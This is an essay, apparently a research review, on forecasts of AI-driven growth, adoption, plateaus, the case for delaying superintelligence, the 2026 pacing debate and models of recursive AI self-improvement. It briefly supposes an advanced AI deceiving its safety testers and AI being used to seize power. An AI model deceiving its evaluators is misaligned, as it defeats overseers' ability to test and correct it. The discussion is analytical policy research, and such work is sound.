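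At one doubling a year, a 20-fold rise takes just over four years, and Binder expects people to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. If they had not, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Moving workers between jobs also takes time, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a month, and extra workers cannot speed up research that has to wait for mice to age. Binder's reply is therefore more convincing for factories than for research.

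Most of the disagreement is about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's main simulation shows slow growth largely because they assume that automation continues much as it has since 1950. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute to weak links, which economists consider a far more serious constraint than AI researchers do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

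Even if automation is slow, most of the gains could come near the end. If tasks always have to be done in fixed proportions, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and machines take over another one per cent of all tasks each year, then going from 50 to 51 per cent automation raises output by 2 per cent, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues on similar grounds that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth at the end.

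The last weak links might not be human, though. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects growth after 2030 to be limited mostly by constraints such as energy, which retrained workers could do little to ease.

### Slow adoption

The best-known argument that organisations will be slow to absorb AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades.

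Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. The last stage usually takes longest. Electrifying American factories, for example, took about 40 years. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

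Adoption may be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at one hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think greater intelligence would not remove the need for such tests. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI system would have to learn it by trial and error, and could do so only as fast as people would let it make mistakes.

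Critics at the AI Futures Project objected that AI already spreads much faster than electricity did, since workers use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on the technology. Before GPT-5, for example, fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users used its more capable "reasoning" models on a given day.

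The two sides later found that they agreed more than they had seemed to. In a joint article in November 2025, they accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly an AI that could replace people in almost any kind of work, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

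Binder assumes that such an AI exists, so he expects adoption to delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He thinks AI workers would join the economy much as skilled immigrants do, without much need to redesign workplaces first. Since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he considers a few years of adoption negligible. That is fair for a few years, but if adoption took 40 years, as it did with electric motors, it would take up most of the time AI was supposed to save.

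Slow adoption of AI in laboratories, chip factories and construction would matter a great deal for technological maturity, but slow adoption in most offices would matter little, because a mature civilisation only needs to have its capabilities available, even if they are not widely used.

### What has happened to output so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok show the share rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with the question unchanged. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of American firms to use AI. But the survey doesn't measure how much work AI does for each firm. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to write a menu counts the same as a bank that has handed thousands of tasks to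 AI.

Programming is a better test of what happens once people do adopt AI, because it is one of the things AI does best. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared AI's effects at several stages of software production. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

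This roughly fits Amdahl's law if coding was a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing else had become faster. Speeding up 36 per cent of the work 2.8-fold makes the whole about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only about 56 per cent, until AI also sped up tasks such as testing, review and deciding what to build. The calculation is crude, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been worthless. The downloads suggest that people's limited time to try new software is another constraint, but new programs may also need time to find users.

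The study is good evidence that gains in one task lead to smaller gains in the finished product. It doesn't show how much smaller they would be if AI did the other tasks as well.

### Levelling off

Slow progress would still lead to technological maturity in the end. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astronomer Corbet (2025) considers a more pessimistic possibility, that civilisations stop advancing at a fairly ordinary level. He aims to explain the Fermi paradox, which is that astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation spreading across the Galaxy, although one could have done so in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

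Corbet proposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and that their technology levels off somewhat above ours. None of them surrounds its star with solar collectors or fills the Galaxy with probes. As evidence that such a limit might exist, he points to signs of slowing on Earth:

- scientific papers and patents have become less "disruptive", meaning less likely to replace the work that came before them;
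- Moore's law has slowed, and so has the growth in power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers;
- Americans use less energy per person than they did in 1979.

He adds that future discoveries in physics may be less useful than past ones. Electromagnetism transformed technology, but nobody knows what engineers would do differently if they found out what dark matter is.

The first two signs fit a plateau and steady progress that requires ever more resources equally well. The third is weak evidence of a plateau, because Americans became much richer over the same period while their machines became more efficient and some heavy industry moved abroad. All three also come from a world in which people did nearly all the research, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if research effort rose a thousandfold.

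Our failure to detect other civilisations is not strong evidence of a plateau either. Corbet accepts that we would expect it if civilisations were very rare, but he prefers not to assume that humanity is so unusual. He also admits that self-replicating probes are a weak point in his own explanation. They need no exotic physics, so every civilisation must have some reason to stop sending them, because a single exception among the 100,000 could fill the Galaxy. He suggests that after meeting about a hundred others with much the same technology, a civilisation would lose interest and start to worry about what its probes might become.

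Corbet says that if the limit comes from what science allows, it should apply to every civilisation. In that case his plateau would itself be technological maturity, at a much lower level than Bostrom expects, and AI could still help humanity reach it sooner. The plateau would keep civilisations from maturity only if they stopped short of what they could feasibly achieve.

When one technology slows, nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive in time to keep overall progress accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains, he thinks each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, while its successor begins a steeper one, so technology as a whole keeps accelerating. On this view, a slowdown in Moore's law shows only that chips of the present kind are nearing the top of their curve. The paper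 also notes that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Bostrom criticised Kurzweil for relying on fast-moving fields such as computing, when the world economy doubled only about every 20 years.

### Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau

Bostrom distinguishes a plateau at today's level from one that begins after some further growth. He thinks the first is implausible because change would have to stop during one of the fastest periods of change in history. Writing in 2009, he noted that if recent growth continued, the world would be about seven times richer by 2050. That requires growth of more than 4.5 per cent a year. Growth has since been nearer 3 per cent, which is still far from a standstill.

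A plateau at a later stage would need an explanation, and Bostrom considers several. Physical law is an unlikely cause because it seems to permit posthuman ways of life. Technical difficulty is also unlikely because it would have to block every route at once, as he argues when defending the Completion Conjecture. Societies might also become too complicated to manage, but Bostrom doubts that the necessary technologies would require societies much more complicated than today's.

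The remaining possibility is that humanity refuses to go further. Bostrom points out that the refusal would have to involve every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to work without transforming human life. A world that prevented research by controlling everyone's thoughts, for example, might already count as posthuman.

Bostrom's argument is strong against a permanent plateau but much weaker against one that lasts 300 years, because it concerns what would happen given enough time. The claim about AI is that it could save most of that time. The routes also may not be independent. If they all need more computing power, or people willing to pay for longer and longer projects, a single shortage could hold them all back.

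### Telling a delay from a lasting limit

Economic growth is a poor guide to whether a limit on automation is permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 per cent of tasks will always need people. The division of income does eventually differ. Machine owners end up with all the income if machines can do everything, but their share falls towards zero if a few essential tasks always need people, because everything that machines do has become so cheap.

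The cost of automating a task could give an earlier sign of whether a limit will last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes tasks that are very expensive to automate from essential physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. People might keep doing both kinds for a long time, but if computing power could grow without limit, only the second kind would need them forever. Suppose a machine that can rewire an old building costs 1,000 times as much as an electrician. If its cost falls by 30 per cent a year, the machine becomes competitive in about 19 years, so the need for electricians only delays automation. If its cost hardly changes while research effort rises a hundredfold and engineers try several designs, a lasting limit becomes much more likely.

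Researchers could apply the same test to their own projects by recording the share of time spent on steps that AI has not made faster. If that share fell from 20 to 5 per cent over a decade, the maximum possible speed-up of a project would rise from 5-fold to 20-fold. If it stayed at 20 per cent despite much better AI, projects that depend on one another still could not become ten times faster. Even that would show a limit only in the fields measured, and a permanent plateau would require similar limits on every route to maturity.

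## The case for slowing down, changing the order or refusing the goal

A forecast that AI could bring technological maturity within decades is not a reason to want it so soon. Some writers would accept a long delay to make the transition safer. Others care more about which technologies come first than about the date, and some reject the goal itself.

### What a delay costs

One of the best-known arguments for patience begins with a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the nearby galaxies. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars. Advanced computers around each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind might need 10¹⁷. On these figures the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once, so a century of delay would lose roughly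 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or destroy most of its potential for good. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts every possible future life equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years, to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

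That figure assumes that civilisation will be almost perfectly safe afterwards. If it instead faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every century, a percentage point of safety would be worth only about a thousand years of delay. That is still far longer than any pause in AI development that governments might seriously consider.

Arriving is also not enough. In 2013 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes:

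- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, because it collapses for good, collapses repeatedly or stops advancing.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

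Reaching maturity sooner would leave less time for the first two to happen. It would not in itself prevent the last two, and haste could make them more likely. If a dictator used AI to take permanent control of a mature civilisation, the future would be flawed even though maturity had come early.

But going slowly also has dangers. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend much on safety. Faster growth can improve its long-run chances of survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term, because it shortens the time until the society is rich enough to protect itself.

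### Protective technologies first

If Bostrom's Completion Conjecture is right, continued research will eventually produce the dangerous capabilities along with the useful ones, but people can still influence which come first. In 2002 he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later described three kinds of technology worth speeding up, namely those that make a risky technology safer, defend against its misuse or replace it.

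The order in which technologies arrive matters because AI may not speed up every field equally. Suppose that, without AI, terrorists could design a pandemic virus in 20 years, and doctors would need 30 years to learn to make vaccines fast enough to stop it. The world would be exposed for ten years. If AI made all research ten times as fast, the exposure would last only one year. But virus design might depend mostly on computation, while vaccines also need trials and factories. If AI sped up virus design tenfold and vaccine development only threefold, the virus could arrive in 2 years and the vaccines in 10. The exposure would last eight years and begin 18 years sooner.

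A policy of this kind requires people to know which technologies are protective, but many are both protective and dangerous. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the programmers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered what would happen if protection came too late. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the secret, but students would work it out and scientists in other countries would rediscover it.

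Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks a general defence would need far stronger global governance and policing, including constant surveillance of everyone.

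In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that researchers on existential risk often treat technological progress as close to inevitable, and so pay too little attention to slowing or stopping dangerous research. They also warned that the proposed defences could themselves be dangerous, since a government with worldwide surveillance might abuse it.

The second objection is serious because a permanent surveillance state could itself be a flawed realisation. The first applies more to some technologies than to others. Nobody could police a bomb made from household materials without watching every household. The largest AI training runs, however, need huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much power as a city, so a government could restrict them by inspecting a few companies. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as better algorithms let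 people train equally capable systems on fewer chips.

### Decisions that come too fast

Even technologies that are not black balls can force difficult choices on the societies that develop them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade would bring many of these choices in quick succession, and that some would be hard to reverse. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

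The choices ahead might include who may command armies of drones, what rights conscious machines should have, and who owns the resources of other planets. Later AI may be much wiser than people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can wait for it. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, if AI will soon search much faster. But they give three reasons for not leaving everything until later.

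Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable systems to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came next. Some solutions also take years, however good the advice, because governments have to negotiate treaties and officials serve fixed terms. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them, but once it had won it would have no reason to share.

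MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for rapid progress and to slow the fastest part if they can, though they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall. They also want to change the order in which AI itself develops, so that good forecasting, fact-checking and negotiating systems come early. Having these systems even a few months before the problems arrive might matter.

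Their evidence that early decisions last is weaker than their argument about speed. They point out that the main treaty on outer space has been in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. But nobody has been able to mine an asteroid profitably in that time, so governments have had little reason to break it.

### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and better medicine could save many of them. *Astronomical Waste* already noted that speed matters much more on a "person-affecting" view, on which the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway matter, but it is no loss if other happy people are never born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what such a view implies for people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

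His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching gives a longer life on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

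which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. A delay in the medicine matters much less. Even if it took 20 years to arrive after a successful launch, the cut-off would still be about 95 per cent.

Waiting can also make a launch safer, so a second model asks when to launch. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and that safety research reduces it at a steady rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest average life is

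t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk that everyone dies if launched today | Risk falls 1 per cent a year | Risk falls 10 per cent a year | Risk falls 50 per cent a year | Risk falls 90 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
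| 20 per cent | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 per cent | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 per cent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If the research is fast, it is soon finished, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting usually loses more lives than it saves.

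The results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. If launching AI now carries a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19 per cent. Someone who accepted the same risk figures but gave equal weight to a billion years of future lives would wait about 170 years, or about 38 years if other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year.

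Bostrom also allows for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the average number of years left would be the same. Adding this caution lengthens the waits somewhat, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens them.

His most detailed model separates the time it takes to build superintelligence from any pause before widespread use. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumption being right, and a system clever enough to deceive its testers might be harder to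 study than its predecessors. A company with a finished system would also be under great pressure to use it rather than wait.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers, or chips and algorithms could keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

On the web forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration and ignore its qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible position. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

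### Refusing the destination

All these arguments assume that technological maturity would be good if humanity reached it safely. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama rejects part of that goal. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, which he called "Factor X". If biotechnology changed that essence in some people and not others, it could undermine the belief that everyone deserves equal respect. He also thought our good and bad traits are too closely connected to improve separately, so people who never felt jealousy, for example, might never feel love. He wanted governments to regulate biotechnology, and in 2004 he called transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, the world's most dangerous idea.

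Bostrom answered that equal rights need not depend on a shared essence. Societies have extended rights to groups they once excluded, and people of very different abilities already live under the same laws. This is a good answer to the claim that enhanced and unenhanced people *could not* have equal rights, but it is less reassuring about whether the enhanced would still respect the rights of the unenhanced once they no longer needed their cooperation.

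Fukuyama's objection applies to changing human nature, not to technological maturity itself, because a mature civilisation could choose not to redesign people. But it would have to keep making that choice for as long as the technology remained available.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader attack in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace many of the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the movements helped inspire the race to build AI that can do everything. In their view, the promise of a future utopia distracts from the harm AI companies do now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They recommend building systems with a defined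 purpose, because engineers cannot properly test a machine that is supposed to do anything.

In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticised earlier versions of the argument for lumping together people who disagree and overlooking left-wing traditions of transhumanism. An idea's history also does not settle whether it is correct. Parents' free choice of an embryo differs from a government's forced sterilisation of people, although critics reply that many free choices can still produce strong social pressure.

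Gebru and Torres are partly right that much of the argument about AI risk is between people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, and Nate Soares called in 2025 for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that they too seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on the history, and it is the part of their case that should most trouble someone who wants technological maturity.

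### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate pause.

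On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so even the slower pace he wanted would be fast. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

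President Donald Trump rejected restrictions on AI, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). At the end of that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He did preside over a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to police themselves. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan.

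Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on 30 November. He now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators inside the companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also proposed letting regulators block models that passed capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but he gave no values for the thresholds. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence before companies had proved their safeguards.

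David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers much of this objection but would leave their models unregulated. By contrast, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and thinks that by racing to build superintelligence the company encourages others to do the same.

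American rules would not bind Chinese developers. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher suggests that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger clear. He expects an immediate agreement on AI that improves itself to be harder to reach.

The most specific proposal for controlling self-improvement is Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If developing each new model took six months, the 60-to-90-day wait would extend that to eight or nine months at most, since researchers could keep working with the older model. If AI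 had cut the development time to one month, the wait could triple or quadruple it. The rule would therefore greatly slow an intelligence explosion but have little effect on ordinary progress.

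## Whether AI research on algorithms can keep speeding itself up

A rule that makes companies wait between models matters most if each model speeds up work on the next. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether better algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run AI systems, could sustain this speed-up without more chips. Improving algorithms requires no new factories or power stations, so a self-accelerating loop could begin before anything changed in the physical world. The loop could also slow down and stop as ideas get harder to find.

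### The threshold

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research on AI. Their labour is

L = C × A

C is the compute they run on, and A is their efficiency, or how much research work they get out of each unit of compute. (Earlier, A stood for the technology of a whole economy.) If A doubles, so does the workforce. Putting this into the growth equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), gives

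dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a proportional growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, this rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β. Progress then accelerates because the extra labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even after the parallelism penalty.

Writers state this threshold differently, and some use the same letter for different quantities. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, while the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. The ratio is easier to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames it as whether algorithms at least double in quality when developers double the research effort on them with the same number of chips.

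The table shows how much a small difference matters when the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months and efficiency in the model becomes infinite. In the bottom row, which is below the threshold for a runaway, progress keeps slowing, but ten doublings still make AI about a thousand times as efficient within about ten years.

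### Progress in steps

The equation treats AI as improving at every instant, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its speaker. The sound seems to swell smoothly, but if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A smooth equation works well for steps that short, but a step in AI research may take months or years.

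A finite number of steps can't add up to infinity, however large the steps are. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and each six-month generation adds the square of the current figure. Efficiency rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after two and a half years. In the corresponding equation for continuous growth, efficiency becomes infinite after six months.

Ord proves that in a model where AI improves in discrete generations, efficiency becomes infinite by some fixed date if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. Efficiency then becomes infinite within that year even if each generation adds only 1 to it. But if each generation takes six months divided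 by its number (six months, three months, two months, one and a half months and so on), the total time grows without limit, and efficiency can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain from each generation.

Doubling times are a poor guide to whether efficiency will blow up, meaning grow without limit in a finite time. If every generation takes six months but successive ones multiply efficiency by 10, 100 and 1,000, the doubling time falls from 1.8 months to 0.6. Efficiency still can't blow up, because each generation takes as long as the last.

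Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that this is what normally happens when a feedback loop is strong but its generation time has a minimum. For example, if efficiency grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date.

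In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. The number measures how much a gain in AI raises later research productivity relative to how much harder it makes the next gain. If it is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits growth, and a small gain can at most multiply by the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain would grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers a company had.

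In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a self-accelerating loop. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress at first. Studying a single company may miss a loop that spans several. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, but also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, tools and departing staff. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

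### Where growth would stop

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own "scaffold", the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds. Redesigning the main training run takes months, and replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest rounds of improvement change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower parts also changed.

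He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Efficiency would at first grow at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would accelerate. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle at a steady but much faster rate, before efficiency levelled off near some ceiling.

The pace of improvement would then depend heavily on the shortest possible generation time. If each generation doubled efficiency and took at least three months, efficiency could rise 16-fold a year. With a minimum of one month, it could rise about 4,000-fold.

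How far this process could go is just as uncertain. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Progress might also stop much earlier. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI, may at their best fall far short of what other methods could achieve with the same compute. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. The AI system that starts the process might also have flaws that prevent its successors from getting very far.

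An intelligence explosion that stalled once AI became excellent at programming would not bring technological maturity, because the resulting machines could not quickly invent and build the remaining technologies. But rapid progress doesn't require AI research to keep accelerating. A steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

### Efficiency and capability

The formula L = C × A assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

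Tadepalli's model therefore distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. With fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, an intelligence explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When AI technology advances by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. As in the weak-link formula, σ measures how easily one task can make up for another.

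Very rapid progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for too little progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Unlike Aghion and his co-authors, Tadepalli finds that an explosion does not require AI to do every task, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

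Tadepalli estimates both conditions from past growth rates. The "efficiency returns" are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, and they have to exceed 1. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary so widely that whether the returns exceed 1 depends on which estimate is right.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns on this estimate alone |
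|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language-model training that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

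A weighted average that puts half the weight on the cost of running models also gives 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Other researchers' central estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

The estimate of capability returns is higher, at 3.45, but its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives it from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. On the assumption that research tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

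The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to 30 per cent. The capability returns would then be about 1.4, which is still enough for the research to keep speeding itself up. But if research tasks also couldn't substitute for one another at all, the returns would fall to about 0.5.

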